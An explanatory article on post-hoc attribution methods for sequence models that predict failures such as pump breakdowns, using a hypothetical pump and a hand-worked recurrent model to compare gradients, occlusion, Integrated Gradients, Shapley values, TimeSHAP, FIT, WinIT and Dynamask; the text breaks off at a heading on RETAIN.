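# Do explanations that name influential earlier inputs show what a sequence model uses to predict failure?

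## What an explanation of a predicted failure claims

A sequence model is a machine-learning model that reads inputs in order, such as sensor readings, events or messages, and predicts an outcome from them. The outcome is often a failure, such as a machine breaking down, a patient deteriorating, a student dropping out, an insurance claim missing its deadline or an AI agent giving up on its task. For machines, models often estimate the number of operating cycles left before failure, called remaining useful life. *MsFormer* (2026) describes a growing effort to predict remaining useful life from sensor data with transformers, the architecture behind today's language models.

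Such a model returns a number without giving reasons. Post-hoc explanation methods explain the prediction after training, without changing the model. They usually produce an attribution, which gives each earlier input or time step a number representing its share in one prediction. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe attribution as distributing credit or blame for a prediction among the inputs. They use "explanation" more broadly, to also include rules, worked examples and accounts of what would have changed the result.

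### A pump, thirty readings and one sentence

In a hypothetical chemical plant, a monitoring system records a pump's vibration, bearing temperature, flow, pressure and motor current every hour. A sequence model takes the last 30 hourly readings and the maintenance log as input and estimates the risk that the pump will fail within a day. Today its estimate is 0.70.

The hours are numbered from 1 to 30, with 30 the most recent. The log's only entry is that a technician greased the bearing at hour 10. The bearing temperature rises from 58 °C at hour 11 to 66 °C at hour 12, and is back at 58 °C by hour 16. An attribution method runs on the prediction, and the engineer on shift sees the result as a short phrase giving the main reason for the alert, "the temperature rise 18 hours ago".

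The phrase already goes beyond the attribution. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) computes attributions for a feature across the whole sequence, for a whole time step, or for one feature at one time step. The engineer's phrase is based on the third kind, an attribution to the temperature at hour 12. But a rise is a relation between two readings, and whoever designed the display added that word. If the output depends on the level of 66 °C and not on the jump from 58 °C, the word "rise" may be wrong even though the attribution is right.

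Real systems are often simpler than this one. In *Short-Horizon Predictive Maintenance of Industrial Pumps Using Time-Series Features and Machine Learning*, Alghtus, Gannan and colleagues (2025) used the same five kinds of signal, logged every minute from a centrifugal pump at a petrochemical company in Qatar. They first trained a recurrent network on raw 60-minute sequences, but training was unstable and the results were weak, so they switched to tree-based models that take each window's mean, spread, extremes and slope.

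### How an early reading reaches the output

A recurrent network carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from one hour to the next. At each hour it computes a new state from the old state and the new reading:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Here xₜ is the reading at hour t, hₜ is the state after that reading, and f is a function the network learned in training. The network computes the risk from the last state, h₃₀. The temperature at hour 12 enters h₁₂, and it can affect the risk only if the state retains information about it through 18 more updates, each of which mixes another reading into a state of the same fixed size. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) calls this an information bottleneck, and adds that the training signal linking a late error to an early input can shrink exponentially with the distance between them. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), a common recurrent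 design, has gates that regulate what the state keeps and drops.

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, did away with the running state. In their architecture, the transformer, each hour's reading becomes a vector v. For the position that produces the prediction, the network computes a weight α for every hour, all positive and summing to one, and adds up the vectors in those proportions:

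c = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + α₃₀v₃₀

The reading at hour 12 enters the sum in a single step, with weight α₁₂, and would still take only one step if it were ten times as old. The sum does not depend on the order of the inputs, so the designers add a code to each input that marks its position. They also stack the layers, with six in the original encoder. From the second layer on, the vector at hour 12 already contains parts of the readings from other hours.

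In both designs, earlier inputs can strongly affect the prediction. Bento and colleagues applied their method to a recurrent model that flags bank account takeovers. In flagged sequences, the newest event accounted for 41% of the score on average, and most of the rest came from a few events shortly before it. These shares are attributions, so they depend on the method's assumptions, but they suggest how much an explanation of the newest input alone would leave out.

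### Plausible, faithful, causal

The engineer can take "the temperature rise 18 hours ago" in three ways. She may find it convincing given what she knows about pumps, in which case the explanation is plausible. She may take it to mean that the model's output of 0.70 depends on that reading, and if it does, the explanation is faithful. Or she may take it to mean that the temperature rise is causing the pump to fail. Only this causal claim would give her a reason to cool the bearing.

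She knows that heat can make a pump bearing fail, so she may read the temperature rise as a cause, but heat is just as often a symptom. Lev Nelik, writing in the trade magazine *Pumps & Systems*, explains that hot oil thins until it no longer separates the balls of a bearing from their track, so metal touches metal, friction grows, cracks start and the bearing eventually fails. For the pump he analyses, bearing life falls by roughly half between near-ambient temperature and 180 °F (82 °C). The bearing maker SKF, in Reliable Plant's *SKF provides tips on troubleshooting bearing temperatures*, warns that a rise of 28 °C may halve the oil's viscosity and start runaway heating. But *Why anti friction bearings are heating up*, a troubleshooting page by the pump maker GIW, lists misalignment, faulty mounting and too much or too little lubricant among the likely root causes of the heat, and a technician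 greased the invented pump two hours before its temperature rose.

Plausibility, faithfulness and causal truth can come apart completely, and the pump shows how.

Suppose first that the model bases its output on the maintenance log. In its training data, crews mostly greased pumps that already sounded rough, so greasing entries were associated with failure. Replacing the temperature at hour 12 with an ordinary value leaves the predicted risk at 0.70. The pump does have a fault, but it is a leaking seal, and the brief warmth did no harm. The explanation is plausible to the engineer, who has seen hot bearings seize, but it identifies neither what the model used nor what is wrong with the pump.

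Now suppose the output does depend on the reading at hour 12, so that replacing it with an ordinary value lowers the risk to 0.25. A loose sensor lead caused the jump, and the bearing never warmed up. The model learned to associate such jumps with failure because older pumps have both worse wiring and more breakdowns. The engineer recognises the sensor glitch and dismisses the explanation as nonsense, but the explanation is still faithful, and it would be useful to the model's developer.

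In the remaining case, the heat was a real sign of damage. The oil film was too thin for an hour or two, which started a crack that will make the bearing fail tonight. But the model's prediction was based on the vibration of the last three hours, and the attribution method picked out the temperature by mistake. The explanation is therefore right about the pump but wrong about the model. The engineer does not believe it, because 66 °C is well below the usual limit of 82 °C and the bearing cooled down long ago.

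She reads the same words each time.

### Faithfulness and its degrees

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard definitions of plausibility and faithfulness. It is an opinion paper about language-processing models, but its terms are now used well beyond them. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". The paper gives the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the accompanying explanation shows how the model reached it. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst outcome, because the judge has no reason to look further.

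Jacovi and Goldberg also hold that people cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. This limits what can be concluded from a common kind of evidence, experts' agreement with explanations. In the bank study, fraud analysts recognised a typical takeover pattern in the explanations (enrolment, then login, then transaction), and Bento and colleagues offer that agreement as support for the model. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, the agreement shows that the explanations are plausible but not that they are faithful, since a method that tended to highlight whatever analysts expect would have produced the same agreement.

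Better decisions by users do not show that an explanation is accurate either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the model when the highlights look sensible, and they do better at their task, although none of the highlights reflects what the model used.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation is shorter than the computation it describes, so it loses information and must diverge from the computation for some inputs. Anyone who looks long enough will find such an input, so every method eventually fails a yes-or-no standard, which they consider unproductive. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. A method might describe the pump model well during steady running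 and badly during start-up, and an engineer who knew this could still use it on most days.

The exact measure of faithfulness was left open in 2020, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem. Part of the difficulty is that the definition refers to a model's "reasoning process", and nobody has settled what that is. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) define faithfulness more plainly as accuracy about the model's behaviour on a particular input. They argue that even this definition is incomplete until someone specifies what the explanation is supposed to assert.

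In the pump example, suppose that high temperature and high vibration are each enough to raise the predicted risk, and that both are high today. If we replace only the temperature reading with an ordinary value, the risk falls just from 0.70 to 0.68, because the vibration keeps it high. If we keep the temperature reading and replace everything else with ordinary values, the risk is still 0.66. The claim that "the temperature rise mattered" is therefore false if it means that the prediction depends on the rise, but true if it means that the rise is enough to support the prediction. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that many disputes over whether an explanation is faithful concern choices of this kind, and that the explanation's intended use should decide between them. For an engineer who wants to know what the alert is based on, it is usually enough that the attribution matches what the model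 does with its inputs, provided she knows which of the two meanings is intended.

### The prediction, the failure and the model as a whole

Explaining a prediction of failure is a separate task from explaining the failure itself, even when the alert turns out to be correct. The pump is still running when the engineer reads the explanation, and it may run for another year. If it does, there is no failure to explain, but certain inputs still produced the prediction of 0.70.

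In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) describe a chain in which the explanation approximates the model and the model approximates the world. Faithfulness concerns only the link between explanation and model, so even a perfectly faithful explanation does not by itself show what caused the failure. In *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026) make the same distinction for medicine, where an attribution identifies a contribution to a model's output but does not by itself identify an effective intervention.

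An attribution is also local, meaning it concerns one prediction. The Qatar study instead ranks inputs by their importance to a trained model across many cases. Flow variability ranked first with 60-minute windows and lowest pressure ranked first with 120-minute windows, while the temperature trend ranked second in both. An engineer could learn from these rankings that temperature trends generally matter to these models, but not whether one mattered to a particular alert, which might have come from pressure alone.

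Alghtus and colleagues trained the models behind this ranking to predict an "early warning" state rather than a breakdown. They defined that state as any sensor passing the 95th percentile of its own past values, which for temperature was about 55 °C. A temperature that is already climbing will often cross that threshold soon afterwards, so the temperature trend may rank high partly because of how the researchers defined the labels. The ranking therefore offers little evidence about what breaks pumps.

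Local attributions can still suggest problems in a model's general behaviour. In the bank study, the client's age received notably high attributions, and a later audit found that the model wrongly flagged older clients more often. The audit confirmed a problem that the attributions had suggested, though it did not prove that each of them was faithful.

### Who receives the explanations

*LSTM VS. Feed-Forward Autoencoders for Unsupervised Fault Detection in Hydraulic Pumps* (2026) suggests that attribution methods could help maintenance engineers understand why a system raised an alert, and so trust the system more. Trust is an awkward goal, though, because a plausible explanation can increase it whether or not the explanation reflects how the system made its prediction.

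Shanklin and colleagues describe a doctor who checks whether a model's diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. If the explanation is unfaithful, the doctor may rely on the wrong grounds. A teacher might read that a student's risk of failing a course comes from missed assignments in week three, and a case manager might read that a claim will probably run late because of a handover between two offices. Both are likely to act on the explanation, by following up on the missed assignments or changing the handover, and the action helps only if the causal claim is true.

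Developers more often need the faithful account. If a loose sensor lead causes a model's error, they want the explanation to show that, even if it seems implausible to a pump engineer. Developers of AI agents, systems in which a language model works through a task by calling tools and reading the results, need both kinds of account. Their sequence is the agent run, recorded as messages, tool calls and results. They want to know which step a failure predictor responded to and which step sent the agent wrong.

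## Computing which earlier inputs mattered

Some attribution methods measure how sensitive the output is to each input, and others replace inputs and rerun the model. These methods measure slightly different things, so two of them can rank the same readings differently without either being wrong. A recurrent model small enough to calculate by hand shows how this happens.

### A model with three readings

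The model takes three hourly readings, x₁, x₂ and x₃. Each gives the excess over a normal value, so 0 means normal. At every hour the model halves its old state and adds the new reading:

hₜ = 0.5 hₜ₋₁ + xₜ, starting from h₀ = 0

The predicted risk is F = σ(2h₃ − 5), where the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the readings are 8, 2 and 1. The state is 8 after the first hour, 6 after the second and 4 after the third, so the risk is σ(3), or 0.953. With three normal readings the risk would be σ(−5), or 0.007, so an attribution method has to account for a difference of 0.946.

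The last state expands to h₃ = 0.25x₁ + 0.5x₂ + x₃. The oldest reading, x₁, contributes 2 of the state's 4 units, and x₂ and x₃ contribute 1 each.

### The gradient, and where it vanishes

The gradient is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes by a tiny amount and the others stay fixed. For this model it is

∂F/∂xₜ = 2F(1 − F) × 0.5^(3−t)

which gives 0.023 for the oldest reading, 0.045 for the middle one and 0.090 for the newest. The oldest reading, which supplied half of the state, comes last.

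The gradient calculation is correct, but it measures the effect of a small change to a reading. An engineer looking at a value 8 units above normal usually wants to know how those 8 units affected the prediction. Multiplying each gradient by its reading partly answers this. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call the product a reasonable starting point, because people who work with linear models routinely multiply coefficients by values to inspect them. In the hand model, the products are 0.18, 0.09 and 0.09. The oldest reading now ranks first, but the products add up to 0.36, far short of 0.946.

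Saturation explains the shortfall. The sigmoid is steep in the middle and almost flat near 0 and 1, so once the risk is high, small changes to any input barely affect it. If the first reading is 16 instead of 8, the risk rises to 0.999, and the gradient for that reading falls from 0.023 to 0.0005. Yet returning that reading to normal would lower the risk to 0.27. Sundararajan and colleagues give a simpler example, a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though x is the only input and increasing it from 0 raised the output from 0 to 1.

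Gradients for old readings can also be small because the model has forgotten them. In a 30-hour version of the hand model, the gradient for the hour-12 reading would include a factor of 0.5¹⁸, about four millionths, which would correctly reflect how little that reading still affects the prediction. Saturation shrinks the gradients of all readings by the same factor in this model, whereas forgetting shrinks only those of old readings, so comparing gradients across hours helps distinguish the two. The comparison is less clear in a larger network because saturation can also occur at intermediate steps.

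Gradients take little compute because a single backward pass through the network, an operation also used in training, produces them for every signal and hour. The analyst needs access to the model's internals, though, which a vendor may not provide.

### Replacing one reading at a time

Occlusion needs only the ability to run the model. The analyst replaces one reading with a reference value, runs the model again and subtracts:

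Oᵢ = F(x) − F(x with xᵢ replaced)

For readings of 8, 2 and 1, occlusion with normal values as replacements gives the oldest reading a score of 0.68 and each of the others 0.22. Saturation does not harm occlusion in this example. If the oldest reading is 16 instead of 8, its score rises to 0.73, even though its gradient almost disappears.

The scores 0.68, 0.22 and 0.22 add up to 1.13, more than the whole change in risk, so they are not shares of it. Each score measures how much the output depends on one reading when the others stay the same. This makes occlusion unreliable when either of two readings is enough to produce the output. If the readings are 16, 8 and 1, the first two supply 4 units each. Replacing only one of them leaves the risk at 0.993, so each gets a score of 0.007. Replacing both would lower the risk to 0.05. The same problem arises with the pump in which high temperature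 or high vibration alone was enough to raise the alarm. An engineer who saw only the occlusion scores would conclude that neither mattered.

Replacing several readings together can solve this, but someone must decide which ones. Yadav and Subbian (2025), in *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, worked with 231 clinical variables recorded every five minutes for a week, or 465,696 pairs of variable and time. They judged it infeasible to process the pairs one by one. Sliding a longer window over the record is faster, but nobody knows beforehand how long a stretch of readings led to the prediction.

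### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients to get around the flat regions. The method takes the gradient at every point on a straight line from a reference input to the actual input, averages these gradients and multiplies the average by the distance the reading has moved:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here x is the actual input, x′ is the reference input, and α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the actual input.

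In the earlier example, the readings are 8, 2 and 1, and the reference is three normal readings. At a fraction α of the way along the line from the reference to these readings, the last state is 4α. The gradient for the oldest reading is close to zero at the start, peaks at 0.125 when α is 0.625, and falls to 0.023 by the end. Its average is 0.059, and multiplying by 8 gives an attribution of 0.47. The other two readings get 0.24 each. Before rounding, the three attributions add up to 0.946.

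They always add up in this way, a property called completeness:

Σ IGᵢ = F(x) − F(x′)

According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives the size and sign of an attribution meaning. An attribution of 0.47 represents an increase of 47 percentage points in predicted risk over the reference, and a negative attribution represents a decrease. Another property, implementation invariance, means that two networks computing the same function receive the same attributions, even if they are built differently. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass a score backwards through the layers by special rules, lack this property.

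The straight line from the reference to the input is one of many possible paths. Any other path along which the readings move steadily from one to the other would give attributions with the same total, but the individual attributions would generally differ. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs equally. A program approximates the integral by adding up gradients at points along the line, which they say takes between 20 and 300 calls to the network.

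Completeness also requires a continuous output. Suppose the monitoring system reports only "alarm" or "no alarm", with the alarm starting at a risk of 0.5. This output jumps at the threshold and is flat everywhere else, so its gradient is zero at nearly every point on the line, and Integrated Gradients returns zero for all three readings even though the alarm has gone off. The analyst has to attribute the underlying risk score instead. Occlusion works on the alarm directly, because removing the oldest reading lowers the risk to 0.27 and the alarm no longer goes off.

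### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the readings. The analyst starts from the reference input, restores the actual readings one at a time in some order, and notes how far the output moves when reading i comes in. Averaging over all possible orders gives its Shapley value:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

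The sum runs over every set S of readings that leaves out i. |S| is the number of readings in S, n is the total number of readings, and v(S) is the output when only the readings in S have their actual values.

Three readings can enter in six orders. With readings 8, 2 and 1, the oldest one comes first in two of these orders and changes the risk by 0.262. In the other four it comes second or last and changes the risk by 0.684. Its Shapley value is the average over all six orders, 0.54. A Shapley value therefore combines a reading's effect alone, measured when it enters first, with its occlusion score, measured when it enters last. These are the two senses of "mattered" that differed in the pump example.

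For the three sets of readings used so far, the four methods give these attributions, from the oldest reading to the newest:

| Method | Readings 8, 2, 1 | Readings 16, 2, 1 | Readings 16, 8, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.023, 0.045, 0.090 | 0.0005, 0.0009, 0.0018 | all below 0.00001 |
| Occlusion | 0.68, 0.22, 0.22 | 0.73, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.47, 0.24, 0.24 | 0.66, 0.17, 0.17 | 0.44, 0.44, 0.11 |
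| Shapley value | 0.54, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.87, 0.06, 0.06 | 0.48, 0.48, 0.03 |

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both satisfy completeness, yet they divide the change in output differently among the readings 16, 2 and 1. Integrated Gradients divides it in proportion to the units each reading supplies to the last state, 4 to 1 to 1. Shapley values give the oldest reading more because, whatever the order in which the readings are added, adding that one produces most of the rise along the steep part of the sigmoid. Sundararajan and colleagues give a starker example, in which the output is the smaller of two inputs, the reference is (0, 0) and the actual input is (1, 3). The first input is always the smaller one along the straight line between these points, so Integrated Gradients assigns it the entire change, while Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference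 for either result somewhat subjective.

Computing exact Shapley values requires running the model on every subset of the n inputs, which takes 2ⁿ runs, or about a billion for thirty hours of input. KernelSHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, runs the model on a sample of subsets and fits a linear formula to the results. The fit gives the most weight to subsets that contain almost none or almost all of the inputs. With 30 inputs, a subset containing one input has a weight of 1/30, while a subset containing fifteen has a weight of less than a billionth because there are so many subsets of that size.

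### TimeSHAP

KernelSHAP takes a single row of inputs. In a recurrent network, an analyst who varies only the newest reading and keeps the old state fixed will attribute everything to that reading. Treating the old state as one extra input would give the past a single combined score, which would not show which hour mattered. Bento and colleagues therefore change the sequence before it enters the network, so that the network recomputes every state.

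The pump's history can be laid out as a grid with five rows, one for each signal, and 30 columns, one for each hour. A second grid of the same size holds the average value of each signal in the training data. To compute attributions for events, TimeSHAP switches whole columns between the actual and the average values. To compute attributions for features, it switches whole rows. In both cases it runs the model on many such mixtures and fits

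output ≈ w₀ + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₘzₘ

where zⱼ is 1 if column (or row) j has its actual values and 0 if it has the averages. The constant w₀ is the output when everything is average, and wⱼ is the attribution of column or row j. The attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and w₀. The averages ignore the readings that remain in place, which is a form of marginal replacement.

This takes a lot of computation for long sequences, so TimeSHAP first groups the oldest events. It splits the sequence just before the newest event and treats the older and newer parts as two players. Two players allow only four combinations, so four runs give an exact Shapley value for the older block. TimeSHAP then moves the split back one event at a time until the older block's value, ignoring its sign, falls below a chosen tolerance. It then treats that block as a single event. If the first 20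 hours of the pump's history form such a block, eleven players remain and 2,048 combinations are enough.

Because the test measures only a block's total effect, it can miss inputs whose effects cancel. If the warm bearing at hour 12 raised the pump's predicted risk by 0.2 and the greasing at hour 10 lowered it by 0.2, the test could label a block containing both as unimportant.

Attributing a prediction to single cells, such as the temperature at hour 12, would involve 150 players even before counting the maintenance log. To reduce that number, TimeSHAP first computes the event and feature attributions and keeps the hours and signals that pass a threshold. Each cell where a kept hour meets a kept signal becomes its own player. The other cells of each kept hour are grouped into one player, as are the other cells of each kept signal. The pruned events form one more player, and all remaining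 cells form another. Two kept hours and two kept signals therefore give 4 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 10 players. Bento and colleagues assume that the most important cells are those where a kept hour meets a kept signal, so a single decisive reading from an otherwise unremarkable sensor could stay hidden in a group.

In a 2020 bank study, pruning 1,000 flagged sequences at a tolerance of 0.025 cut their median length from 138.5 events to 14. The study limited each explanation to 32,000 combinations, which was enough to compute exact event attributions for 10% of the original sequences and 58% of the pruned ones. Across ten repeated calculations, the standard deviation of the attributions was 1.71 times their mean for the original sequences and 0.98 times for the pruned ones. Even after pruning, the typical spread was nearly as large as the attribution itself, though values close to zero may inflate this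 ratio.

The newest event's share also varies widely around its average of 41%. In one sequence, which scored 0.57, the newest transaction contributed 0.36 and a transaction four events earlier contributed 0.17. In another, which had 286 events and scored 0.84, the newest event contributed only 0.001, so the earlier events were already enough for the model to flag the account. More than half of that score came from a change of account settings four events earlier, after which the thief logged in and began moving money.

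Unlike bank events, which arrive as complete records, hospital data have gaps. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (Escudero-Arnanz, Soguero-Ruiz and colleagues, 2024) adapts TimeSHAP to irregular intensive-care records and to a recurrent model that makes a new prediction at every time step. Each prediction can then have its own attributions.

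### Explaining a change in the prediction

When a model predicts every hour, a user may care less about today's risk than about what made it jump. Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, built a method called FIT (Feature Importance in Time) for this purpose. It compares predictions by their Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. The score of a reading S at time t is

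I(S, t) = KL(pₜ ‖ pₜ₋₁) − KL(pₜ ‖ pₛ)

Here pₜ is the prediction from all readings up to time t, and pₜ₋₁ is the prediction before the readings at time t arrived. pₛ is the prediction from the earlier history plus the reading S, with the other readings at time t unknown. The first term is the shift to be explained, and the second is the part S leaves unexplained.

Computing pₛ requires values for the unknown readings. FIT trains a second model, a generator, to learn how the signals usually develop and vary together. The generator produces sets of values that fit both the history and the reading S (conditional replacement). The original model makes a prediction for each set, and FIT averages the predictions.

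Suppose the pump's predicted risk rose from 0.10 at hour 11 to 0.40 at hour 12, a divergence of 0.311 using natural logarithms. If the temperature at hour 12 alone takes the risk to 0.35, a divergence of only 0.005 remains, so the temperature scores 0.306. If the motor current alone leaves the risk at 0.10, it scores zero. If the flow alone takes the risk down to 0.05, further from 0.40 than before, it scores −0.245. The sign therefore shows whether a reading accounts for the shift, but not whether it raised or lowered the risk. A temperature that explained a fall from 0.40 to 0.10 would also score above zero.

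FIT keeps one reading and hides the others from the same hour, the reverse of occlusion. It can also score several readings together, which helps when no single reading is informative. Tonekaboni and colleagues give the example of heart rate and blood pressure, whose uncorrelated changes can signal that a patient is unstable.

A delayed effect escapes FIT, however. If the temperature at hour 12 first moves the prediction at hour 14, there is no shift at hour 12 for it to explain. By hour 14 it belongs to the history, which FIT leaves untouched. Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, address this with WinIT (Windowed Feature Importance in Time). They measure the effect of a reading at time a on the prediction at a later time b as a difference between two removals:

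I(a, b) = i(a…b) − i(a+1…b)

The term i(a…b) is the change in the prediction at time b when a generator replaces the sensor's readings from a to b. Replacing only the reading at time a would change the prediction little, because the sensor's next readings carry much of the same information. In the pump, replacing the temperature readings from hour 12 to hour 14 might change the prediction at hour 14 by 0.40, while replacing only those at hours 13 and 14 changes it by 0.05. Hour 12 then receives the difference, 0.35. If starting the replacement at hour 11 changes the prediction by 0.41, hour 11 receives 0.01.

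WinIT then averages a reading's effects over a window of predictions, beginning with the one at the reading's own time step. In simulations where the label changed some time after a spike, FIT almost never identified the right reading, and WinIT nearly always did. Leung and colleagues used a ten-step window in those simulations. With that window, WinIT could credit the temperature at hour 12 for predictions up to hour 21, but not for the prediction at hour 30. It therefore could not produce the explanation "the temperature rise 18 hours ago", even if the model used that reading.

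### Learning a mask

Dynamask, the method of Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, searches for a small set of readings that is enough to reproduce the prediction. It gives every cell of the grid a mask value m between 0 and 1. A cell with m = 1 keeps its reading. As m falls, the reading fades into the average of its neighbours in time:

new value = m × reading + (1 − m) × local average

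Suppose the pump's bearing temperatures from hour 10 to hour 14 are 58, 58, 66, 64 and 62 °C. Their average is 61.6 °C, so a mask value of 0.25 at hour 12 changes that hour's reading from 66 °C to 62.7 °C. Other versions blur the series or average only past readings.

The program runs the model on the faded sequence and compares the output with the original prediction. It then adjusts the mask to reduce two penalties. One grows as the prediction moves away from the original. The other grows as the sorted mask values move away from a target list in which a chosen fraction are 1 and the rest are 0. For the pump's 150 cells and a fraction of 2%, the target contains 3 ones and 147 zeros. Raising the fraction step by step selects more readings in order of importance.

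Enguehard (2023), in *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*, calls this search the preservation game, which hides as much as possible while keeping the prediction. The deletion game hides as little as possible while changing the prediction as much as possible. When either of two readings is enough for the prediction, the preservation game can succeed by keeping only one, so the other's absence from the mask does not show that the model ignores it. Enguehard's method also learns what to put in place of the hidden readings, whereas Dynamask uses a fixed blur or average.

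Dynamask fades each reading into the local average, so it is well suited to finding spikes and sudden rises. But if a bearing has stayed at 66 °C for all 30 hours, the local average is also 66 °C. Fading then changes nothing, and the mask can fall to zero without affecting the model's prediction. A model might therefore base its whole prediction on that constant level without Dynamask marking a single temperature reading.

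Mask values also have no sign. The search needs gradients through the model, which limits the claim that the method works with any black box.

Yadav and Subbian compared 14 explanation methods on two patients, using a model that updates its prediction of circulatory failure every five minutes, and recommended learned masks. Gradient, Shapley-based and occlusion methods produced maps that changed sharply from one prediction to the next, and FIT's scores jumped over time. The masks varied smoothly and strengthened before the failure began. Their smoothness makes them easier to read, but it is weak evidence that they show what the model used. The model may have relied on different readings five minutes later, and Dynamask can be trained with a penalty on quick changes, which makes its masks smoother by design.

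None of these methods shows directly whether the order of the readings matters to the model, although the word "rise" in the engineer's display implies that it does. Sood and Craven (2021), in *Feature Importance Explanations for Temporal Black-Box Models*, test this for a model as a whole. Their method, TIME, swaps one sensor's series for the same sensor's series from other cases and measures how much the prediction error grows. It then narrows the effect to a window of time and shuffles the readings inside that window. If shuffling does not increase the error, the model probably uses the level of the readings there and not their order. Like the ranking in the Qatar pump study, this result summarizes many cases, so it does not show whether the order mattered in today's alert.

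### A recent clinical use

In *Real-time prediction of cardiorespiratory deterioration during paediatric critical care transport*, Kapur, Li and colleagues (2026) applied Integrated Gradients to two transformers that predict deterioration in children being taken to intensive care. They used records from 1,519 journeys by a specialist team in London. Both models take second-by-second vital signs from the last 15 minutes, a summary of up to two earlier hours, and some facts about the child. One estimates the risk of respiratory deterioration in the next 15 minutes, and the other the risk of cardiovascular deterioration. Given one period that preceded a deterioration and one that did not, the respiratory model assigns the higher risk to the first 85% of the time, and the cardiovascular model does so 79% of the time.

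In one case the respiratory model gave a risk of 0.91 for a child who did deteriorate. Blood pressure, earlier cardiovascular events, exhaled carbon dioxide and breathing rate had the largest attributions. Kapur and colleagues ranked the inputs by the absolute size of their attributions, because positive and negative values for the same vital sign would otherwise cancel over time. As a result, a clinician reading the ranking cannot tell whether blood pressure raised or lowered the risk, and the absolute values no longer add up to the change in risk.

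They also tracked the attributions through one child's journey. The child's blood pressure spiked three times and its attribution surged three times, which they took as a sign that the model's logic agrees with clinical thresholds. The formula for Integrated Gradients weakens that inference because it multiplies the average gradient by the difference between the reading and the reference. A model that gave blood pressure the same fixed weight at all times would therefore also show three surges.

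At the chosen threshold, only about one respiratory alert in eight preceded a deterioration, and the other seven would have equally detailed attributions.

### Choosing a method

Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements between methods to choices that users rarely see, such as what counts as an absent input and which reference or path the calculation uses. They want every published attribution to state these choices. Practical limits dictate some of them. A hospital that can only send data to a vendor's model and read back a score cannot compute gradients, and a display that must refresh every few seconds leaves no time for thousands of model runs. In the table, "internals" means access to the network's gradients, and "predictions" means the ability to run the model on altered inputs.

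| Method | Access needed | Cost | Sign | What it can name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Internals | One backward pass | Direction of a small change | Sensor and time |
| Integrated Gradients | Internals | 20 to 300 gradient calculations | Raises or lowers the output, compared with the reference | Sensor and time |
| Occlusion | Predictions | One run per reading or window | Raises or lowers the output, if the analyst keeps the sign | Sensor and time, as finely as the window allows |
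| TimeSHAP | Predictions and training averages | Up to 32,000 combinations in the bank study | Raises or lowers the output, compared with the averages | Sensor, time, or both for selected cells |
| FIT | Predictions at every step and training data | Training a generator, then several runs per reading | Shows whether the reading explains the shift, not its direction | Sensor and time |
| WinIT | Predictions at every step and training data | Training a generator, then several runs per reading for each prediction in the window | No direction | Sensor and time, within the window |
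| Dynamask | Internals | A separate search for each sequence | No direction | Sensor and time |
| TIME | Predictions and cases with known outcomes | Repeated runs over a whole test set | No direction | Sensor and time window, for the model as a whole |

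## Reading attention weights as an explanation

Gradients, reruns and learned masks all take extra work after the prediction. A model with attention seems to avoid that work, because it already computes a weight for every earlier step while making the prediction. An engineer could print the 30 weights for the pump's last 30 hours and take the hour with the largest weight as the reason for the alert.

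The weights start as scores. At each hour t, a small part of the network computes a score eₜ from that hour's vector, and a function called softmax converts the scores to weights:

αₜ = exp(eₜ) / Σⱼ exp(eⱼ)

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the model adds up the hours' vectors in those proportions. The weights are appealing as an explanation because they need no reference input and are part of the computation they are supposed to explain. But each weight applies to a whole hour, so it cannot single out the temperature sensor, and a positive weight does not show whether the hour raised or lowered the risk.

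### RETAIN, a model built around its weights

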